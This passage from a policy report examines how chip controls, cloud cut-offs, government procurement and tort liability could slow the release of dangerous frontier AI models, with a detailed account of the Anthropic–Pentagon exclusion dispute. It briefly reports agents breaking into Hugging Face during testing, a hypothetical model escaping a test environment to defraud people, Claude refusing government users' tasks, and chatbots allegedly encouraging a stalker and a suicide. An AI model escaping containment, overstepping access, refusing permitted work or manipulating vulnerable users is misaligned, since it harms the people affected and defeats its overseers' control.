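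Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be more chips than Huawei has installed at Horinger. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had long played the problem down, but at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

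China has become least dependent on American suppliers for running models. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). An American order to stop supplying DeepSeek could slow its next model, but would probably not take its current ones offline.

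### Would a cloud company cut off a developer?

Cloud companies can refuse service without a government order. Amazon's standard customer agreement lets it suspend a customer immediately upon notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to others or could expose Amazon to liability. But frontier developers negotiate their own contracts and mostly keep the terms private. A developer that commits to spending billions of dollars would naturally ask for protection against sudden suspension.

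Amazon also has little incentive to cut Anthropic off, since it would lose revenue and reduce the value of its own stake in the company. In June, Amazon's findings about Fable 5 reached the government, and the Commerce Department imposed the restriction. This is only one episode, but it suggests that an investor may be more useful for providing warnings than for cutting off access.

A compute provider that competes with its customer has different reasons to refuse service. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, owns the chips at Colossus 2 and develops the Grok models, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic among the site's users. SpaceXAI would lose rent by cutting Anthropic off but might gain customers for Grok. That possible gain makes a refusal more likely, but also less trustworthy, because outsiders could not easily tell whether the decision was about safety or business. Anthropic would probably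 bring an antitrust claim. Competition also complicates monitoring, since Curl and Rozenshtein warn that closely tracking what customers do could expose trade secrets about training, which few developers would want a competitor to have.

The clearest precedents come from outside frontier AI. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, saying the network had failed to remove posts encouraging violence. A federal judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found another host. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

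Both companies acted within days or weeks of a public scandal, so cloud providers can refuse important customers. But Microsoft learned the essential facts from journalists, because it had promised customers not to look at their content. A cloud company that keeps a similar promise to an AI developer may be among the last to learn what a model can do.

Parler's return also shows that a refusal by one provider has limited effect. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceXAI, and could probably keep a reduced service going if any one of them withdrew. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so no cloud company can deny it compute. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that cloud providers serve only developers under independent supervision. This would work only if nearly all the large providers joined, and it would still not cover providers that develop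 their own models.

### How soon each form of denial acts

Closing a cloud account is the fastest way to deny compute. In the hypothetical case used earlier, the government decides on day 40, the developer complies on day 45, and an open-weight equivalent appears on day 150. If the government instead orders the cloud company to cut the model off, the model stops on day 40 and the public gets 110 days of protection rather than 105.

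Five days is a small improvement, but it assumes that the developer cooperates in the original case. If the developer instead goes to court and keeps the model online until day 120, protection without the cloud order falls to 30 days, and the order adds 80 more. The order is much less effective if the developer can move the model to its own chips within a week.

Cutting off compute during training can work even better, because the capability never reaches outsiders. But someone has to recognise that the unfinished model is dangerous, and a cloud company can see how many operations a customer uses but not what the model can do. The developer could test partly trained versions, but it would have little reason to report a bad result to the company that can cut off its compute, unless a law or contract required it to.

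A ban on chip sales would not restrict the hosted model in this example, because the developer already has its chips. The ban would affect only the models it trains next year or later. Export controls can still help with the timing test by delaying the foreign equivalent. If they delay it from day 150 to day 240, a suspension on day 45 provides 195 days of protection instead of 105. Chip controls can therefore make faster levers more valuable, but the additional 90 days provide no protection without a faster lever.

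Once a developer has published a model's weights, cloud companies can only refuse to host copies. This inconveniences people who don't own a suitable server, but a criminal group or an intelligence service can buy one.

Officials must therefore impose chip controls years before the capability they want to delay appears, when they know least about it. The United States imposed its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and more than three years before Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking ability.

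## Procurement: conditions and exclusion by public buyers

Governments buy AI models as well as regulating them. Their contracts can require suppliers to test a model or report security incidents. They can also exclude a supplier, which means refusing its bids and sometimes forbidding other contractors to use its products on government work. Public buyers can often set these conditions or exclude suppliers without a new law, but neither step makes it illegal to release a model to everyone else.

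Australia's ban on DeepSeek shows that a government can exclude a company's products from its own use without restricting their release. In February 2025 the Australian government barred the Chinese company's products from federal devices and systems on security grounds, and several other governments did much the same. The ban may well have protected government data, which was its purpose, but other Australians could still use DeepSeek's chatbot or download its open weights.

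### When a buyer's terms reach everyone else

Conditions can affect the wider market more than exclusions do. In 1993 President Clinton ordered US agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a voluntary power-saving standard. Manufacturers found it easier to make nearly all their machines meet the standard than to run a separate line for the government, so private customers got the power-saving machines too.

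A developer that cares only about profit will change its product for everyone, keep a separate government version, or give up government sales, whichever costs it least. Suppose those sales earn a developer $100 million a year, and a separate version would cost $30 million. If the government demands outside testing that costs $10 million, the developer will test the product it sells to everyone. If the government demands a change that would drive away $500 million of private business, the developer will make the separate version. If that version would instead cost $150 million, the developer will give up government sales.

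Conditions on how a developer builds and tests a model are the most likely to spread to the public version, because it usually shares an underlying model with the government version. Testing that model's hacking ability or better protecting its weights therefore benefits the public as well as the government. Conditions on use spread much less. Anthropic sold the Pentagon a separate product, Claude Gov, under a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, while its commercial customers remained under a stricter policy.

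Direct government sales are a small part of a leading developer's business. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the agreement could account for about 0.7 per cent of it. The total government share is higher, because agencies also buy Claude through contractors and cloud companies. Even so, a developer of this size could afford to lose the agreement.

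*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) noted that procurement alone cannot cover developers who do not sell to government. A company that gives away open weights, or sells only to private customers, has no public contract to lose. Requiring certified audits for contract eligibility has the same weakness.

### Two kinds of contract condition

In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies order from, published a draft clause for AI purchases. The clause would have given the government the right to use a supplier's AI system for any lawful government purpose. This condition would have removed restrictions by overriding the developer's own limits on use. The GSA removed this right from its June redraft. A draft clause does not bind suppliers until the GSA puts it into contracts.

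In January 2026, before the redraft, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract to buy AI services, so the redraft did not settle the matter for the armed forces.

Canada uses its buying power to demand evidence about AI systems. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must assess a system's likely impact before using it to make or support decisions about people, and must publish the results. It must also test the system for bias and, for more consequential systems, get outside experts to review them. The department must keep the right to inspect and test proprietary software, so a supplier that refuses access can't sell for these purposes.

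The Canadian rule is a better template for making AI safer through procurement, although its scope is narrow. It was written for administrative decisions, such as those about benefits and permits, and a system could pass every check and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rule also governs only what a department uses, so a developer that fails the assessment can still release its model to the public.

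### Anthropic's two limits on military use

The American dispute over lawful use began in autumn 2025. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself.

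The Pentagon then proposed to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the talks, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

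Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might treat Claude as indispensable and obtain it without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

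Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to the military.

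### Two statutes for one exclusion

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. Both let the defense secretary exclude a supplier from certain government systems only if he finds that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws define the risk differently, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
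|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful (25 September 2026) |

Section 4713 normally requires the government to notify a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the government can do both afterwards. Hegseth used this emergency route.

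### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March contained the government's entire original justification. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its limits. He also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations, had questioned Claude's use in one operation, and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

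In the lawsuit, Anthropic answered the first of these fears with evidence that it cannot see, alter or switch off a model once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government did not dispute this evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version, which is hard to rule out because nobody can fully inspect a neural network. They accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's, but said the government trusted Anthropic less.

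The Pentagon's argument about reliability was stronger. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation already under way. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier of mission-critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know beforehand how its maker interprets the contract.

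Each incident looks less serious in the California court's account. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had received refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the case of the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The Pentagon's worry was still a good reason to buy from someone else, since a buyer doesn't have to wait for a supplier to fail it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted the Pentagon's right to do so but objected to everything the government did beyond that.

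### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped the government from carrying out Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means.

On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Anthropic was therefore subject to the § 4713 exclusion for the next several months, though it was protected from the other exclusion.

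In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its powers under § 3252. She found no legal basis for forbidding military contractors to deal with the company on unrelated matters. She rejected one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority. Four weeks later the Washington court upheld the § 4713 exclusion by two votes to one.

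The two laws' different wording explains some of this. Lin was interpreting a law about adversaries, while the Washington judges were interpreting one about "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that to "manipulate" a system means to control it skilfully, whatever the motive. On that reading, a supplier that openly restricts how its model works can be a supply-chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had listed the word with sabotage and malicious changes because it was concerned with deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

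Henderson's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better, though the broader dictionary meaning supports Katsas. Almost every software licence limits what the customer may do. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a safeguard against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. The law still requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures, but that is a weak protection if courts largely defer to his judgement.

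The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument, which rests on the order of events. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety for years, and negotiations continued after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The government acted only when he refused the contract term, so Katsas concluded that it was responding to the refusal and not to the company's opinions.

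Lin drew the opposite conclusion from many of the same events. Anthropic's two limits had been in its contracts for two years, and no one at the Pentagon had called them a security risk. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the argument became public, and Michael cited the company's public statements in his memorandum as a reason to distrust it. On 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

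Katsas's account explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why agencies with no military role had to stop too, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from private companies. Lin was considering those broader measures, while the Washington court was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. The two rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to, but Michael's complaints about the press are still hard to reconcile with the Washington majority's reasoning.

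On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably agree to it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can lawfully keep Claude out of its systems, and its contractors cannot use Claude in their work for it.

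### What the exclusion cost

Federal agencies acted quickly on Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the GSA removed Anthropic's models from the platform that supplies AI to other agencies. The Treasury cut off access within a week. FedScoop's *Amid the Anthropic ban, a look at how agencies have deployed Claude* reports that civilian agencies had been using Anthropic's tools for tasks such as programming help and office automation.

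The measures also led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and would reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars".

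That figure is the company's own forecast of its losses without the injunction, and no court has established the actual loss. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the designation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been in force for most of that time. The forecast also includes business that Anthropic would have lost through Hegseth's ban on private dealings, the most damaging measure and the one with the least legal support.

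Some of the damage may outlast the legal dispute. After the September ruling, Blank Rome lawyers suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling does not require this, but a contractor that uses Claude only for private customers must still keep it out of its military work, and may decide that dropping Claude is simpler.

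The exclusion had no visible effect on what Anthropic released to anyone else. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, while the § 4713 exclusion was in force. It limited Mythos to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability, not because of the Pentagon. In June it released Fable 5 to the public. The Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 that month was based on export law.

Excluding Anthropic also created difficulties for the government. Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Scientific American reported that staff would have to remove each integration separately. MeriTalk reported that Michael expected little disruption because the department was already bringing in other suppliers. Anthropic offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost in the meantime.

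A public buyer will struggle to maintain an exclusion when it badly needs the supplier's product. The government later wanted Anthropic's next model, Mythos. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on it, and news reports that Lin cited said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

### A buyer that wanted fewer restrictions

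In this case the seller wanted to prohibit two uses, and the buyer punished it with exclusion. Proposals to restrain AI through procurement usually assume the opposite, that the buyer is more cautious than the seller. The exclusion narrowed the release of Claude, since military users were due to lose it, but the buyer's aim was to obtain a model with fewer limits.

Public buyers can use contract conditions to pursue whatever goals they choose, including goals unrelated to safety. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Another administration could use the same kind of clause to require strict safety tests, and its successor could remove them. Both changes would be easy to make because neither needs approval from Congress.

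The Pentagon can fairly reply that it was defending democratic control. Elected governments answer to voters for how they fight wars, while Amodei answers to his board and investors. If a private company could forbid lawful military operations through its terms of service, it would hold power that few people would choose to give it. Anthropic replied that it claimed no such power, since the Pentagon could buy from its competitors. That argument works while the military has several suppliers of similar quality, but would be much less convincing if only one company had a model the military needed.

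The case is also evidence about the anticipatory effect. Anthropic refused even though Hegseth's threat was explicit, credible and three days from being carried out. A company interested only in profit would probably have dropped the two limits from Claude Gov, where they were contractual terms it had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic had made AI safety part of its identity, so giving way might have driven away staff and damaged its reputation as well as violating its principles. Other developers may be easier to persuade. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and a company with that fear has a reason to leave restrictions out of its government contracts from the start.

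### How fast a clause or an exclusion works

New contract clauses take a long time to come into force. In the hypothetical case used throughout, testers discover on day 10 that a public hosted model can break into well-defended networks, and an open-weight equivalent appears on day 150. Suppose the GSA starts writing a clause on day 10 and publishes a draft on day 40. If revising the draft then takes three months, as it did between March and June 2026, the new version appears on about day 130. Adding it to existing contracts might take another 60 days. The clause would then take effect on day 190, 40 days after anyone could download the equivalent.

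An emergency exclusion is much faster to impose. Hegseth went from ultimatum to formal designation in seven days, so an official who started on day 10 and moved at the same speed would have an exclusion by day 17. Removing the model takes longer. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the same period starting on day 17 would end on day 197. Some civilian agencies, however, blocked Claude within hours.

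In both cases the public gets no protection, because attackers can use the hosted model on day 17 just as they could on day 16. The exclusion stops only the government and its contractors from using the model, which leaves them worse off if they were relying on it to find flaws in their own networks. Exclusion makes more sense when the danger is to the buyer itself, such as when a model leaks official data.

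A clause that is already in force when a danger appears could help more. For example, government contracts could require developers to report dangerous capabilities immediately and let officials test the model. In the original example, the danger was discovered on day 10 and officials took 30 days to decide on a suspension. If better information lets them decide in 10 days, and the developer still takes 5 to comply, the suspension takes effect on day 25 instead of day 45, and protection rises from 105 days to 125. Officials would still need another law to give them the power to suspend the model for everyone, because the contract only gives them information.

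## Liability: the prospect of damages and court orders

Tort law lets people who have never dealt with a developer claim compensation when its model injures them, whereas a public contract binds only the agency and the developer that sign it. Courts usually award compensation long after the injury, so liability restricts release mainly by making developers expect to pay. The strength of that deterrent depends on what a claimant would have to prove and how much money the developer has to lose.

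### Three standards of liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

*B < P × L*

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice *P* is the amount by which the precaution would have lowered the probability.

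Under strict liability, a defendant pays damages even if it was careful. American courts apply this standard to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Whether releasing a frontier model counts as abnormally dangerous is an open question.

Product liability applies to companies that sell products with defects in their manufacture, design or warnings. Lawyers often call this liability strict, but in many American states a claimant alleging a design defect has to show that a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which is close to proving negligence.

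| Standard | What the claimant must prove | If a third party misused the model |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to meet it, causation and injury | The developer may be liable if the misuse was foreseeable and reasonable safeguards would have stopped it |
| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity, causation and injury | The developer may escape if a deliberate crime was the real cause |
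| Product liability | A product, a defect in it, causation and injury | A design can be defective because it ignores foreseeable misuse |

Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to help break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. Courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime, so the hospital must first persuade the judge that the developer owed it a duty of care. It must then show that the model's filters were weaker than they should have been.

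Causation may be the hardest part of a negligence claim to prove. The developer can argue that the criminal would have managed just as well with a competitor's model, and this can defeat the claim completely. Anthropic made the same argument in June about Fable 5's marginal risk. Many American courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, so a hospital that lost revenue but had no injured patients or damaged property might recover very little.

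If the criminal used an open-weight model on a private server, the hospital may never find out which model it was. A hosted model at least leaves records that a court can order the developer to hand over.

### Damages and injunctions

Courts award damages after an injury, but they can grant an injunction before one occurs if the claimant shows that serious harm is likely and that money would not repair it. To get a preliminary injunction, the claimant normally also has to show a good chance of winning the case.

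A court can act quickly in urgent cases. Anthropic obtained its preliminary injunction against the Pentagon's measures 17 days after suing. In this report's hypothetical case, testers find a dangerous capability on day 10, and an open-weight equivalent appears on day 150. If a state attorney general sued on day 20, a judge granted an injunction 17 days later and the developer complied the next day, the model would be offline on day 38. The public would have 112 days of protection before the equivalent appeared, slightly more than the 105 days it got from the government's suspension.

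That is close to the best a court could do. The attorney general would need access to the testers' evidence and a law that makes the danger itself unlawful, and the developer's lawyers would dispute both. Most claimants also sue after they have already been hurt. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a stalking victim alleges that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. She wants punitive damages for what happened, and she also wants an injunction, partly because he was due for release from custody and could start using the chatbot again.

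### When the harm is larger than the developer

Economists favour liability because it makes a company count other people's losses among its own costs. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million, for a net gain to society of $200 million.

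Suppose, however, that the developer's assets are worth $20 billion. It cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards. Under strict liability the precaution saves it 0.5 per cent of $20 billion, or $100 million, so a developer that cares only about its own costs does not spend the $300 million. This developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages, and it therefore takes too little care.

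A negligence rule gives a somewhat stronger incentive in this case. A developer that pays for the precaution has met the standard of care and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it avoids the whole 1 per cent chance of losing its assets.

| The developer's assets | Saved by the precaution under strict liability | Saved by the precaution under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
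| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| $80 billion | $400 million | $800 million |

With $20 billion in assets, the developer rejects the precaution under both standards. It would take the precaution under negligence only if its assets exceeded $30 billion, and under strict liability only if they exceeded $60 billion. These figures assume that every victim sues and wins. If only half of the cases succeeded, both thresholds would double. To apply negligence, a court must also know that the precaution existed and what it cost, whereas strict liability leaves the search for precautions to the developer.

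A payment of $20 billion is plausible. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by American states that its social networks had harmed children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports a settlement of $18 billion, while *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports $16.7 billion. The blog also argues, speculatively, that similar suits could bankrupt OpenAI. Smaller companies are clearly exposed. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, has a Chapter 11 bankruptcy case, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026).

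### Punitive damages for a near miss

A developer can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens, and the courts might not be working by then, but the developer can pay after a smaller accident. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil therefore proposed that when a small accident suggests a much larger one could easily have occurred, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Weil would combine this with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

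In the example above, the developer could pay only $20 billion of the $100 billion loss. At a probability of 1 per cent, the remaining $80 billion amounts to an expected $800 million of uncompensated harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor accident with $50 million in damage. To recover the $800 million in expectation, a court would have to add $8 billion ($800 million ÷ 0.1) to the award for the minor accident.

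If the precaution halves both probabilities, it now saves the developer 5 per cent of $8.05 billion, or $402.5 million, as well as the original $100 million. The total saving of $502.5 million equals the precaution's full benefit to society. It exceeds the cost of $300 million, so the developer buys the precaution.

Punitive damages for small accidents reduce catastrophic risk only if the precautions they encourage also prevent large accidents. A developer might prevent embarrassing small failures and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil would therefore reserve the heaviest punitive damages for accidents whose causes overlap with those of a catastrophe. Some catastrophes may also occur without a smaller accident first, in which case courts would have no earlier case in which to award damages.

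American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would seldom be lawful, and the award in the example is 160 times the compensation. An earlier case, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), gives Weil some support. The court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil wants these damages even where a developer did not act maliciously or recklessly. Legislation would probably be necessary.

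The greatest practical difficulty is estimating the probability of catastrophe. A jury would have to decide whether it was 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, which would change the award from $8 billion to $800 million, and experts could not give the jury a reliable figure.

### What two decades of data breaches suggest

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability will make AI safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (August 2025), they compare AI with cybersecurity, where people once had similar hopes for liability. Companies that lost customers' data faced many lawsuits and bought insurance against them. In theory, courts would gradually define reasonable security and insurers would reward companies that practised it.

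Neither happened as much as supporters expected. Attackers kept changing their methods, and it was hard to prove which precautions worked or which failure had caused a loss. Cases usually settled before a judge could say what reasonable security meant. Lawsuits could even suppress information that everyone needed. In earlier interviews, Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often took charge of investigations after a breach and discouraged written reports, in case a claimant later obtained them. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI and prefer direct regulation of safety.

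The comparison with cybersecurity is more persuasive about evidence than about incentives. A company that suffers a data breach has usually been attacked by someone else, and the makers of the faulty software have largely escaped liability by disclaiming it in their contracts. We can therefore learn little from cybersecurity about what would happen if the maker of a dangerous technology had to pay damages. Frontier developers are also few and well known, and they keep detailed records of what their hosted models do.

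### A safe harbour for misuse

Dean Ball, who proposed the plan for private certification of developers discussed under licensing, thinks a developer should not ordinarily be liable when a customer misuses its model. Someone who loses money to telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and an electricity company is liable for a fire caused by its badly maintained lines but not for what its customers do with the power.

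The plan offers certified developers a conditional safe harbour. The certifier would audit each developer once a year, and a developer that acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence would lose the protection. Ball also suggests that a legislature could withdraw the safe harbour, or weaken it to a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, when a single incident causes more than, say, $500 million in property damage.

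The strongest argument for the plan is that a developer would know the standard in advance. Under ordinary tort law, a developer learns from a jury, years later, whether its filters were good enough. Fear of unlimited claims might also stop a small company from publishing useful open weights that it cannot monitor.

But a frontier model differs from a telephone line because it reads each request and writes the answer, and its developer can train it to refuse. A telephone company doesn't listen to a fraudster's call or help improve the fraud. Much of the catastrophic harm that people fear from AI, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, would come from customers misusing models. The precaution in the earlier example would not save a certified developer any damages for such misuse, so the certifier would have to require it. That makes the lenient certifiers that critics predict more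 dangerous.

Ball would leave developers fully liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when a model escapes from a test environment and defrauds people online. OpenAI would therefore have had no safe harbour in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing.

### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that was unclear about software, and it treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. A model released in June 2026 remains under the old law unless its developer later modifies it substantially.

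A claimant must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. Three changes make the task easier:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that they are likely.
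- A company can't reduce its liability on the ground that a third party, such as a hacker exploiting a weakness in the product, also contributed to the injury.

The last of these puts a European claimant in a better position than an American one in many misuse cases, but only if the model was defective to begin with. If the developer has no base in the EU, the claimant can often sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

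Under the directive, individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Companies can't claim at all. If an AI model disabled a hospital's network, an injured patient might have a case, but the hospital would not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. This would protect a university that publishes weights, but perhaps not a company that publishes them to attract paying customers.

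Developers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Frontier models sometimes do things that no tester predicted, so courts will probably hear this argument often. Member states can exclude the defence.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled some of the gaps by covering fault-based claims, including claims by companies. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between a developer's fault and the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's own law now governs fault-based claims.

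### American bills in both directions

The United States has no general statute on AI liability, so state tort law decides most cases. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court. The first thing the hospital had to prove was a duty of care, which the Senate draft of September 2026 would establish by statute.

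Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes while using their models, if the developers publish certain technical documents. In Illinois, OpenAI supported a 2026 bill, SB 3444, that offered frontier developers protection from liability even for mass deaths if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Publishing a report is a much lighter condition than Ball's annual audit.

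States have proposed wider liability too. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

### The chatbot cases

Most of the evidence on how liability works in practice comes from lawsuits claiming that chatbots encouraged suicide, deepened delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. By 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen, who reviewed federal court records and publications by attorneys general.

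The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old Florida boy died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, and his mother sued that October. On 20 May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the app could be a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's answers as protected speech. The company and its co-defendants then agreed to settle this case and several others. The cases were dismissed in October 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

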